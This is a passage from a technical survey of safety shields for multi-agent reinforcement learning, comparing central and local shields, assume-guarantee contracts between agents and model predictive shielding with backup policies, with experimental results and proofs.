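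To find out whether this hurts learning, they trained agents with central shields, local shields and no shields. The agents on the grid maps used independent Q-learning. In the momentum task, two particles had to swap sides without colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart in either dimension, and the agents used a version of Q-learning with neural networks. The table gives average returns with standard errors. The last column gives the average number of violations in 100 test episodes for agents without a shield, since agents with either kind of shield had none.

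| Task | Start | Central shield | Local shields | No shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | fixed | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 12.3 |
| MIT | fixed | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 0 |
| Pentagon | fixed | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 |
| SUNY | fixed | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 | 0 |
| ISR | random | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 | 2.0 |
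| MIT | random | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | random | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | random | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Momentum, speeds visible | fixed | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 90.7 ± 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Momentum, speeds visible | random | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Momentum, speeds hidden | fixed | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 | 34.3 |
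| Momentum, speeds hidden | random | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 | 115.7 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently does better on the grid maps. That is fair overall, but with random starts the local shields did 8 points worse on the Pentagon map and 5 points worse on the SUNY map. Both differences are more than twice the standard error.

The shields helped most when the agents could not observe the speeds. The agents had no memory, so they could not tell how fast they were approaching each other, but the shields had memory and inferred the speeds from successive positions.

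Oddly, local shields beat the central one there, even though they permit less. Two years later, Melcer and colleagues suggested this might be because a central shield's corrections depend on what the other agent does, which can make learning harder, while a local shield always treats the same observation the same way. But the advantage may not be real. When they repeated the experiment with random starts, the central shield did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

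### Why programs do not compute local shields directly

Splitting a central shield can miss better local shields. Searching for good local shields directly would be an instance of *distributed synthesis*. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) posed the problem of finding a program for each processor in a network with given connections, so that together the processors satisfy a specification whatever the environment does. They proved the problem undecidable for specifications in linear temporal logic, even for two processes that receive different inputs and cannot communicate, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

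The proof, retraced in *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014), turns the halting problem (whether a given computer program ever stops) into a distributed synthesis problem. Each process waits for a start signal and must then print every step of the program's computation. The specification can detect an error by comparing the two printouts when they are at the same step or one step apart. Because neither process can observe when the other started, neither can limit false steps to times when they would go undetected, so both must print the true computation. An algorithm that could decide whether suitable processes exist would therefore also decide whether the program stops, which is impossible. Melcer and colleagues also cite Tripakis (2004), who showed that related problems of decentralized observation and control are undecidable.

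Shields enforce only safety properties, but distributed synthesis is undecidable in general even with that restriction. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two processes that send each other a message in every round, where at least one of the two messages arrives. Synthesis is undecidable in this setting even though each message may contain everything its sender knows, and the proof needs only a safety property. The problem is hard because a sender can be unsure whether its latest message arrived.

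These undecidability results rule out a method that can synthesize local shields for every specification, but many individual problems remain easy. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) states that if two processes each have information hidden from the other, some specification makes the problem undecidable. A collision rule for two carts is not necessarily such a specification.

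The results also depend on the processes knowing different things. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) explains that the standard problem is decidable as long as the processes can be ranked by how much they know about the inputs. Agents that share a label all know the same things about their environment, and under the assumption of the safety theorem, it is easy to decide whether local shields exist for them. Local shields exist if and only if a central shield exists, and prescribing one of the central shield's joint actions in each situation produces them. The difficulty for these agents is finding permissive shields.

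Limiting the memory also makes the search finite. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes *bounded synthesis*, which looks only for programs of a fixed size. A local shield that depends only on the current observation is a table, and there are finitely many tables. But an agent with 100 possible observations and five actions has about $10^{149}$ possible tables, too many for a program to try them all. *Information Flow Guided Synthesis with Unbounded Communication* (2024) reports that no practical methods were known for synthesizing distributed systems in general. It also points out that safety is demanding here because information that arrives late may still be in time to reach a goal, but not to prevent a violation.

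### Agents that see different things

The 2022 algorithm needs a label that every agent can compute, but two robots that each see only their immediate surroundings usually have no such label.

For a single agent with a limited view, a shield can track the set of states the agent might be in. There are finitely many such sets, but their number grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* classifies computing the shield as EXPTIME-complete, so exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. With several agents, each shield must also account for what the other agents may have seen, because that determines what they may do.

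*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) removes the shared label. Its program first chooses independent permissions for every state, as before. For each observation, it then gives each agent only the actions allowed in *all* the states where the agent could make that observation.

Who should get the right of way then also depends on what each cart can sense. Suppose both carts have speed 1, and cart 2's sensor cannot distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 2. Cart 2 has to stop at gap 1, so it also has to stop at gap 2, even if it has the right of way there. The right of way at gap 2 is useful only to cart 1, whose sensor measures the gap correctly.

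A bad choice can even leave an agent with no allowed action. In an example from the paper, two agents must take the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the program prescribes a fixed action for agent 1, agent 2 would have to act differently in two states it can't tell apart. If the program fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match or oppose it depending on the state.

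The simpler of the paper's two methods picks permissions for each state separately and reports failure if some observation has no allowed action. The other lists all maximal independent permissions for each state, such as the two for the carts in $(2,1,1)$. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true, to find a selection that leaves every agent an action for every observation.

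If either method succeeds, it guarantees zero violations under the usual conditions on the model. Both can fail even when local shields exist. The program can let each shield use the agent's last few observations as well as the current one, which sometimes helps.

Melcer and colleagues tested the methods on the grid maps with agents that could see each other only within a distance of 2. Both methods still found shields, because agents further apart cannot collide in the next step. Agents with local shields earned 61.1 and 45.0 points on average, a difference that Melcer and colleagues attribute to chance. Without a shield, agents earned 5.6 points and had 113.4 violations in 100 episodes.

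A harder test had agents that saw only adjacent squares and had to move at every step. Each carried a flashlight that revealed the other agent within a distance of 5 for one step and then had to recharge. Only the SAT method found shields here:

| Grid | Recharge time | Local, no memory | Local, one past observation | Central | No shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
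| 6 by 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 by 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 by 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 9.3 |

Returns are averages over ten runs. On the small grid, shielding lowers returns much more when the agents have less information. With a recharge time of 6, the unshielded agents earned 83.5 points with 5.5 violations, while agents with the best local shields earned 30.0 with none. Remembering one observation improved returns considerably throughout, because an agent that has just seen the other one knows roughly where it can be now. On the large grid, agents with this memory earned more than those with a central shield, although the central results varied widely between runs.

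### Shields that follow a plan

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives local shields a longer memory. The designer writes a small program that describes which states the group may move to next, possibly step by step. A compiler turns it into a global shield and then into one local shield per agent. Each local shield keeps a list of the situations that fit its agent's observations so far and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

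In the simplest example, two agents get the same uninformative observation at every step, so a shield based on the current observation cannot help. But if both agents start from known positions and follow the same sequence of steps, each knows where the other is, and both reach their targets without colliding.

It is less clear whether these shields guarantee zero violations. The abstract claims only that they "substantially reduce collisions", although the collision rate was 0.000 in every reported test with a shield. Without a shield, two agents acting at random on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles collided in 72.7 per cent of runs. However, the tests count a collision only when agents end up in the same cell, so two agents that drive through each other to swap places do not count.

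The shields also sometimes failed to offer any safe action, which Yang and Yoshida count separately from collisions. With three agents on the same grid, each able to see one cell in each direction, the more permissive shield failed in 41.4 per cent of runs. Extending the view to two cells reduced this to 2.2 per cent. The stricter shield never failed, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and all three reached their targets in less than 1 per cent of runs.

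Yang and Yoshida do not prove a general theorem that their local shields are safe, and one detail of the construction would be an obstacle to such a proof. If the global shield has no safe action in one of the situations on an agent's list, the local shield ignores that situation as long as others remain. If the ignored situation is the real one, the agent may receive an action with no safety guarantee.

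Each case can be checked individually with PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models. PRISM computes the highest probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure under any behaviour of the agents. For the two blind agents, both were zero to six decimal places. If the highest collision probability is exactly zero, no policy can cause a violation in that model, and the agents have the same strict guarantee as with a central shield. If the highest failure probability is above zero, the agents also need a safe way to act when the shield provides no action.

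## Shields that rely on other agents' promises

A program has to compute a central shield before it can split it into local ones, and that first step takes most of the computation. Computing each agent's shield separately would take less. The obvious way to do this is to treat all the other agents as part of the environment, so that each shield has to work whatever they do.

This fails for the two carts. In the state $(2,1,1)$, cart 1's most cautious choice is to stop, but cart 2 can then accelerate to speed 2 and close the gap. No speed of cart 1 is safe against every speed of cart 2, so a shield for cart 1 alone would have to block every speed. A larger gap only delays the crash, because cart 1 cannot reverse and cart 2 may keep approaching, so the winning region of this one-sided game is empty.

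*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a method for proving large systems correct one component at a time. The designer proves that each component works if the others behave in a certain way, and then proves that they do behave that way. With shields, each assumption is a promise, meaning a rule that one agent's shield enforces so that the other shields can be less strict. For example, if cart 2's shield makes it stop whenever the gap is 2 and its speed is at most 1, cart 1 can safely choose speed 0 or 1 in state $(2,1,1)$.

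That promise covers a single gap. If cart 1 holds its speed, the carts reach $(1,1,0)$, where cart 1 needs cart 2 to stay still as well. A promise for the whole track could look like this:

| Gap | New speeds to which cart 2 limits itself | New speeds that are then safe for cart 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 5 or 6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 7 or more | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

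From a state such as $(6,1,1)$, cart 2 can keep this promise whatever cart 1 does. Cart 2 can have speed 2 only after a step that began at a gap of 7 or more, and one step shrinks the gap by at most 4. So the gap is at least 3, and cart 2 has time to slow to speed 1 before it must stop. The last column comes from an ordinary safety game in which cart 2 is part of the environment but makes only the moves it has promised. When both carts have speed 1, the two shields together keep as many safe pairs at every gap as any independent permissions can.

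With two carts this saves no computation, because cart 1's game still involves the gap and both speeds. It saves computation when there are many agents and each interacts with only a few others.

### A line of cars and a line of promises

Brorholt and colleagues developed such a method and tested it on their column of cars. Each car behind the leader has an agent that sees the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Once per second, the agent picks an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. If two cars collide, both are damaged and stop.

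Each shield's natural task is to keep its car's distance to the car in front between 0 and 200 metres, as the specification requires. Without promises, only the last car has a shield that can do this. Any other car might be hit from behind, which it cannot prevent, and once damaged it can no longer get out of the way of the car in front. Letting it see the distance to the car behind does not help.

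Each car therefore needs a guarantee that the car behind will not hit it. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it will not hit the car in front without assuming anything. The next car's shield takes that guarantee as its assumption and can ignore collisions from behind, and so on up to the front. Brorholt and colleagues note that human drivers reason the same way.

To state the rule in general, number the agents from 1 to $n$, let $\varphi_i$ be agent $i$'s promise, and write $\langle A\rangle\, i\,\langle G\rangle$ for "if $A$ holds, agent $i$'s shield guarantees $G$". The promises together must imply the safety specification, and the shields must satisfy

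$$\langle \text{true}\rangle\,1\,\langle\varphi_1\rangle,\quad \langle\varphi_1\rangle\,2\,\langle\varphi_2\rangle,\quad\dots,\quad \langle\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_{n-1}\rangle\,n\,\langle\varphi_n\rangle.$$

The proof goes through the agents in order. Agent 1's shield relies on no assumptions, so $\varphi_1$ holds. Agent 2's shield has to work in a transition model without the transitions that the most permissive shield for $\varphi_1$ would block. Agent 1's actual shield may block more transitions, but a shield that works for a larger set of possible transitions also works for a smaller one. So $\varphi_2$ also holds, and repeating this step for each remaining agent proves the rest, up to $\varphi_n$.

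This argument works only if at least one agent's shield assumes nothing about the other agents. If agent 1 relied on agent $n$, every promise would depend on another and the proof would have no starting point. The rule therefore doesn't allow circular dependencies between agents.

These shields must also account for what each agent cannot see. Suppose two agents each set a switch to 0 or 1, each sees only its own switch, and only the combination $(1,1)$ is unsafe. Each setting occurs in some safe state, so a shield that required only one safe state per setting would permit both settings to both agents, and they could reach $(1,1)$. Brorholt and colleagues therefore count an observation as safe only if every state that fits it is safe.

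### From hours to seconds

Each shield in the column depends on only three variables, however many cars there are. The program computed the shield for one car over the full 200-metre range in 6.5 seconds. All nine agents in a column of ten cars face the same problem, so the same shield works for all of them, and a longer column would need no further computation. A central shield for three cars took 78 minutes to compute, even with the range reduced to 50 metres.

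The second test was the chemical plant with ten linked production units. Each unit's agent opens and closes the pipes that feed its tank but cannot stop other units or consumers from drawing on it. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the tanks of units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

Unit 9 cannot guarantee this by itself. It can buy from one outside supplier, but that is not enough when its consumer draws through two pipes at once, so the units that feed it must also have something in their tanks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore had every unit promise never to run empty. Units 1 to 3 can keep this promise without relying on other units because they can buy enough from outside. Units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down the plant. The units differ only in whether they have one or two outgoing pipes, so two kinds of shield were enough, and computing them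 took less than a second.

The promises in this example are stricter than the specification, which allows units 1 to 8 to run empty. They rule out some safe behaviour, but they allow the shields to be computed separately.

### Training agents one at a time

The promises also simplify learning. Without shields, what happens to a car depends on the cars on both sides of it. Once the shields rule out collisions from behind, it depends only on the traffic ahead. Brorholt and colleagues use this in *cascading learning*, which trains the agents one after another:

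1. Pick an agent whose observations do not depend on any agent that is still untrained.
2. Train it, then fix its policy.
3. Repeat until every agent has a policy.

In the column, the promises start with the last car, but training starts with the car behind the leader. The next car then learns to follow that one, and so on to the back. In the plant, the promises start with units 1 to 3 and training starts with unit 10.

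This avoids the usual problem that each agent's environment changes while the others learn. Brorholt and colleagues prove that an agent following any given policy makes the same observations with the same probabilities in training as when all the finished policies run together. If every agent also finds its best policy and that policy is unique, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change of policies can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. The result may still be far from the best for the group because each agent minimizes only its own cost, so a car near the front, for example, has no reason to drive smoothly for the cars behind it.

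They compared cascading learning against a single shielded policy for all agents and against MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. MAPPO trained here without a shield but received a penalty for every step in an unsafe state. The table gives the lowest costs they report. In the column, the cost is the sum of all distances between cars over 100 seconds, and in the plant it is the price of material bought from outside.

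| Method | Column of ten cars | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Shields, cascading learning | 26,435 | 172 |
| Shields, one policy for all agents | slightly below 71,871 | 292 |
| No shield, MAPPO | 16,854 | 291 |

The figure of 71,871 is the average cost of shielded agents that act at random, so the single policy learned almost nothing. The task was probably too hard because the policy had to choose among joint actions of nine cars.

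The costs in the column, averaged over nine distances and 100 seconds, correspond to an average distance of about 29 metres with cascading learning and 19 metres with the best MAPPO policy. Under that policy, the cars drove very close together and risked crashes. Most MAPPO policies did much worse, often with costs above 100,000. This was mainly due to penalties for violations, which continued to the end of training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the shields, because cascading learning also used a different learning algorithm.

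### When two agents rely on each other

Some useful promises have no order. Suppose cart 1 should have the right of way at a gap of 5 and cart 2 at a gap of 6:

| Gap | New speeds of cart 1 | New speeds of cart 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 7 or more | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

Each cart's promise depends on the other's, so the ordered rule does not apply. If cart 2 broke its promise at gap 5 and both carts moved at speed 2, they would reach gap 1 with cart 1 moving too fast to stop as promised. If cart 1 broke its promise at gap 6 and both carts moved at speed 2, they would reach gap 2 with cart 2 moving too fast to stop.

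A safety proof that lets each shield assume the other's promise can reach a false conclusion. Suppose both carts promise that they will never collide, and each shield may assume that the other cart keeps its promise. Under this assumption, each cart keeps its own promise whatever it does, so both shields permit every action and the carts can crash. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* uses an example of this form, two unrestricted systems with the same property, to show that the circular rule is unsound without an extra condition. Engineers also run into this problem. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, warns users of commercial tools for checking chip designs to watch out for circular properties.

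Shields can avoid circular reasoning by relying on other agents' promises only up to the present. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with nine road junctions whose traffic lights must prevent congestion. If all nine start uncongested, and each can stay that way for one more step whenever its neighbours are uncongested now, then none ever becomes congested. It isn't enough to assume that each junction stays uncongested only as long as its neighbours do, because all nine could be congested from the start. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which checks computer networks piece by piece, cites a proof of this kind by Misra and Chandy from 1981. Kazemi and colleagues use the idea to obtain a lower bound on the probability that all components meet their specifications, which is a weaker guarantee than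 zero violations.

For the carts, the induction uses three facts about the current state: the gap is at least 1, neither cart has speed 2 at gap 1, and cart 2 does not have speed 2 at gap 2. They hold in $(6,1,1)$. Whenever they hold, both carts can keep their promises in the next step, and if both do, the facts hold again afterwards.

Agents can rely on each other's safety promises because a broken safety promise must first break at some particular step. Until then, all promises have held, which is enough for each agent to keep its own for one more step, so no promise can be the first to break. This argument fails for liveness promises, which don't break at any particular step. If each of two carts promises to move as soon as the other has moved, both can stay still forever without breaking their promises.

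It is less clear whether mutual reliance makes more proofs possible. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that proofs using the circular rules it defines can be converted efficiently into non-circular proofs, and vice versa. The carts' promises can be put in order if cart 1's promise is split in two. Cart 1 can limit itself to speed 1 at gaps 2, 3, 4 and 6 without help. Cart 2 can rely on this limit to keep its whole promise, which then allows cart 1 to stop at gap 1. However, the ordered rule for shields gives each agent only one place in the order, so it would need to be extended to cover this proof.

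### Certifying a whole contract at once

Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together instead of looking for an order. Each contract has one promise per agent, written in the safety fragment of linear temporal logic. As with any specification that needs memory, a program translates each promise into an automaton and combines the automata with the transition model.

The program certifies a contract if it passes two tests:

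1. **The promises are strong enough.** Every run in which all agents keep their promises satisfies the safety specification.
2. **The agents can keep them.** The starting state lies in the winning region of the combined system, where any broken promise counts as a violation.

For the second test, the program uses the deletion algorithm with one change. It keeps a state only if each agent can be given an independent set of one or more permitted actions such that every combination leads to a remaining state, whatever the environment does. When the algorithm stops, the program picks such sets for each remaining state, and each agent's sets form its local shield.

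The change leaves the same states as the ordinary safety game, because a single joint action is already a set of independent permissions that allows each agent one action. A contract therefore passes the second test exactly when a central shield could enforce all its promises.

This is also why the reasoning is not circular. The program checks that every combination of permitted actions keeps all promises and leads to a state with permissions of the same kind, instead of assuming that any promise holds. Adalat and colleagues then prove, by the same induction as for a central shield, that no promise is ever broken, so the specification holds by the first test.

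Any choice of permissions that passes the check is safe. To choose among the safe options, Adalat and colleagues first maximize the total number of actions on all agents' lists, then the number of joint actions the lists allow. In $(4,1,1)$, where adding actions one at a time can end with three safe pairs, this rule gives the four pairs in which both carts choose speed 0 or 1. Comparing all options soon takes a lot of computation. An agent with five actions has 31 possible lists, so ten such agents have about 800 trillion combinations.

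Finally, each agent must be able to work out its own list from the active contract and what it has observed. It does not need to know the other agents' lists. If cart 2 cannot tell gap 2 from gap 3, it does not know whether it has to stop, and the proof no longer applies to its behavior.

### Searching for contracts and choosing between them

Many contracts can enforce the same specification, and some are better for the agents than others. In $(2,1,1)$, either cart could have the right of way. If cart 1 is carrying something urgent and cart 2 is empty, the team earns more when cart 2 promises to stop.

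Adalat and colleagues use a program to build and test contracts before training. The designer supplies a vocabulary of statements for each agent, such as "this robot has not blocked the queue". The program builds short formulas from these statements, for example that a statement always holds or that it holds in the next step. It then combines the formulas into contracts, tests each one, and keeps the certified contracts in a library with their finished shields.

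During training, a *multi-armed bandit* algorithm picks from the library. Such algorithms choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and have to balance trying out options against using those that have paid off so far. Here an option is a contract, and its payoff is the team's average return over a block of five or ten episodes. After trying every contract once, the algorithm picks the contract $C$ with the highest value of

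$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+\max\{1,N\})}{N_C}},$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ is the contract's average payoff so far, $N_C$ counts the blocks in which it was active, $N$ is the sum of these counts over all contracts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the algorithm favours contracts it has rarely tried. The agents keep learning in the meantime, so old payoffs become unreliable. The algorithm therefore multiplies all past counts and payoffs by 0.95 after every block, which halves the weight of a result after about 14 blocks.

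The contract changes only between episodes. Adalat and colleagues prove that every episode is then safe, as long as it starts in a state the active contract covers and all agents use that contract's shields throughout.

Switching contracts during an episode could cause a safety violation even if both contracts are safe. For example, the first promise in this section gives cart 1 the right of way, and its mirror image gives it to cart 2. Under the first promise, the carts may go from $(5,1,1)$ to $(2,2,1)$. If they switched to the mirror image there, cart 2 would be free to hold speed 1, while cart 1 would have to stop but could only slow to speed 1, so the gap would close to 0.

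Agents must communicate to change contracts, because they all need to know which contract is active and may have to report their returns. They can do this between blocks and don't need to communicate while they act.

### Can the agents still find the best safe policy?

Adalat and colleagues also prove when a library leaves room for the best possible result. Let $\pi^*$ be a joint policy with the highest expected return $J$ among all safe ones, and suppose it picks a fixed joint action in every state. Let $\Pi(C)$ be the set of policies that contract $C$ permits, and $L$ the library. If some contract in $L$ permits $\pi^*$, then

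$$\max_{C\in L}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi(C)} J(\pi)=J(\pi^*).$$

The proof is that every policy a certified contract permits is safe, so none can do better than $\pi^*$, and by assumption one contract permits $\pi^*$.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in satisfying the assumption. Adalat and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to have a vocabulary and formulas rich enough for the library to contain a contract that prescribes exactly the best joint action in every reachable state. But a designer who could write that contract would already know the best policy. A less strict contract is enough if it permits $\pi^*$, but checking this requires knowing $\pi^*$. In the experiments, the search used only formulas with a single layer of operators applied to the basic statements, so many policies had no contract tailored to them.

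Even if the right contract is in the library, the theorem does not guarantee that the agents will find the best policy. The bandit still has to settle on that contract, and the learning algorithm has to find the policy. Adalat and colleagues give no guarantee that the bandit will converge.

### Six cooperative tasks

They tested the method on six tasks with two learning agents each, or three in Pressure Plate:

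| Task | What must never happen | Contracts tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | a gap of 0, or of 20 or more | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | an agent blocks a route reserved for the other | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | trains on a single track block each other for good | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | an agent tries to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | a runner goes through a door and has no way back | 2 | 1 |
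| RWARE (a warehouse) | an empty robot stays in the way of one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |

The task with the largest search did not have the most certified contracts. In the first four tasks, the program tested one more contract than the search limit, so it probably stopped before trying every contract.

In each task, at most two of the contracts the search kept were stricter than the specification itself. None were stricter in RWARE, where the specification already consists of one rule per robot and these rules can serve as the promises.

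Adalat and colleagues found that ordinary local shields do not exist in RWARE, Connector and Pressure Plate. In Connector, for instance, an agent has no action that could force the other off its reserved route. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal. The runner's way back depends on the others staying in place. For comparison, they used a shield that never lets the runner through a door. With the contract, the two holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through. This contract seems to fit the ordered rule as well, since the holders can stay put whatever the runner does.

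"Ordinary" here means that each shield must be safe whatever the other agents do. The local shields that Melcer and colleagues derive from a central shield need not meet this requirement, because each relies on the others being in place. If all agents can see the full state, such local shields exist whenever a certified contract does, because a central shield then exists too. Contracts add the option of using return to choose among many ways of dividing the permissions.

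Every algorithm trained for a million steps in each of three runs. Where ordinary local shields existed, agents with contracts earned more than agents with those shields, and their returns approached those of a single shielded policy that chooses for all agents. The main comparison plots the team's reward to show how much return the agents keep under the shields, while the claim that no violation occurs depends on the proof and on the model being sound.

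### Who supplies the promises, and what they cost

Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand. They call finding them an art, though in both their tests the promises followed quite naturally from the specification. They suggest that future work search for promises by trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm.

Adalat and colleagues automate the search for contracts, but the designer still supplies the statements used to build them. A statement such as "this robot has not blocked the queue" already contains much of the solution. In Pressure Plate, the search probably contributed little, since the program tested only two contracts.

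Other methods derive the promises from the game. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) computes what a system must assume about its environment. It aims for assumptions that are sufficient, that the environment can satisfy, and that restrict the environment as little as possible. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, apply this to two components that negotiate. In their example, one factory robot cannot collect material if the other stays at the pick-up point forever. The program for the first robot therefore adds the requirement that the other always eventually leaves. The program for the second robot accounts for this requirement and may add others. The exchange always ends, and it finds a contract whenever one exists. However, the method covers two components that take turns, whereas agents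 in a Markov game act simultaneously. Anand and colleagues also did not test it with learning agents.

The two shielding methods differ most in how much computation preparation takes. With ordered promises, each game covers only what one agent observes, which is why preparation for ten production units took less than a second. A circular contract again requires a game over the states of all agents, multiplied by the states of every promise's automaton. The program must also solve such a game for each candidate that passes the first test. Adalat and colleagues found that training with contracts took no longer than with ordinary local shields, about half an hour to an hour per run, excluding the time to prepare the library. Their tests do not show whether the method would work with ten agents.

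Neither paper measures exactly how much the promises reduce return. Brorholt and colleagues could not compute a central shield for ten cars, so they had no safe benchmark for the 29 metres between their cars. Adalat and colleagues could use a single shielded policy as a benchmark because they had only two or three agents, and the remaining loss of return on their tasks looks small.

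## Checking each step at run time against a backup plan

Most of the shields so far require working out in advance what is safe in every state the agents might reach. Dynamic shields avoid this, but they may leave the agents in a state where a violation is unavoidable when their lookahead ends. *Model predictive shielding* also looks a limited number of steps ahead, but accepts an action only if the agents could then reach a state where they can stay safe forever.

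The method relies on a backup policy, a fixed behaviour such as braking to a halt. Before each step, a program simulates the agents taking their chosen joint action and then following the backup policy. If they come to rest safely in the simulation, they take the chosen action. Otherwise they follow the backup policy for that step.

### Why one simulation per step is enough

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced the method for a single robot whose movements a program can predict exactly. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$, let $\pi$ be the learned policy and $\beta$ the backup policy. The designer supplies a set of resting states, from which $\beta$ is certain to keep the system safe forever. For the carts, these are the states in which both stand still with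 a gap of at least 1. A state is *recoverable* if $\beta$ leads from it to a resting state within $N$ steps without passing through an unsafe state. With $R$ as the set of recoverable states, the agents take the joint action

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi(s_t) & \text{if } f(s_t,\pi(s_t))\in R,\\ \beta(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proof is again by induction. Suppose $s_t$ is recoverable. If the learned action passes the check, the next state is recoverable because the check confirms this by simulation. If the learned action fails, the agents take the first step of a backup run from $s_t$. That run reaches a resting state safely, and so does the rest of it from the next state, so the next state is again recoverable. Every recoverable state is safe, so the next state is safe in both cases.

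For this to hold, the system has to start in a recoverable state, and the simulation has to predict the real movements correctly. The designer also has to prove that the backup policy keeps the system safe once it reaches a resting state. The part of the policy that brings the system to rest needs no proof in advance, because the simulation checks it every time. Bastani suggests training that part by reinforcement learning for robots without an obvious way to stop, such as a running robot that must not fall over. Training it badly makes the shield stricter but not unsafe.

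A resting state can be unstable, as when a pole balanced upright falls at the slightest disturbance. Bastani therefore adds a controller that steadies the robot, and he calculates a region around the resting state where this controller is certain to work. The calculation assumes polynomial dynamics. For other dynamics, Bastani uses close approximations and gives up the formal guarantee.

The check takes little computation. For ten robots that need 20 steps to stop, it computes 900 distances, one for each of the 45 pairs of robots at each of the 20 steps. The central shield for ten agents in the earlier example had about $10^{27}$ combinations to check. If the program runs out of time, it can treat the learned action as unsafe and use the backup, which is already known to be safe. But the program has to repeat the check at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding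 with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, a 2026 paper whose method also has to estimate the dynamics from data, reports that this overhead dominates training time.

### Good and poor backups for the carts

Suppose the backup policy makes both carts brake as hard as they can. The recoverable states are then exactly the winning region, where the gap is at least 1 plus the number of carts at speed 2. In this example, model predictive shielding therefore accepts the same joint actions as the most permissive shield, without computing the winning region.

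This works because no other behaviour leaves a larger gap than braking together. Now suppose that cart 2 holds its speed until cart 1 has stopped, and only then brakes. This backup also brings the carts to rest, but it needs more room:

| Speeds of the carts | Smallest recoverable gap if both brake together | Smallest recoverable gap if cart 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | 1 | 1 |
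| (1,1) | 1 | 2 |
| (2,0), (0,2) | 2 | 2 |
| (2,1), (1,2) | 2 | 4 |
| (2,2) | 3 | 7 |

With the poorer backup, the check no longer allows cart 1 to accelerate alone at $(6,1,1)$, because this leads to $(3,2,1)$, where the gap must be at least 4. The worst useful backup can only keep parked carts parked. Only resting states are then recoverable, so the carts never move, as Bastani points out for robots in general.

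Recoverable states always lie in the winning region, because the backup policy is one of the strategies open to the agents, but they may be only a small part of it. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the strictness of these methods to judging an action by whether the backup would work afterwards, even if the agents would stay safe by carrying on. Suppose a robot has to cross a railway line before a train arrives. Braking after the first step would leave the robot standing on the line, so the check rejects that step even if the robot has ample time to cross.

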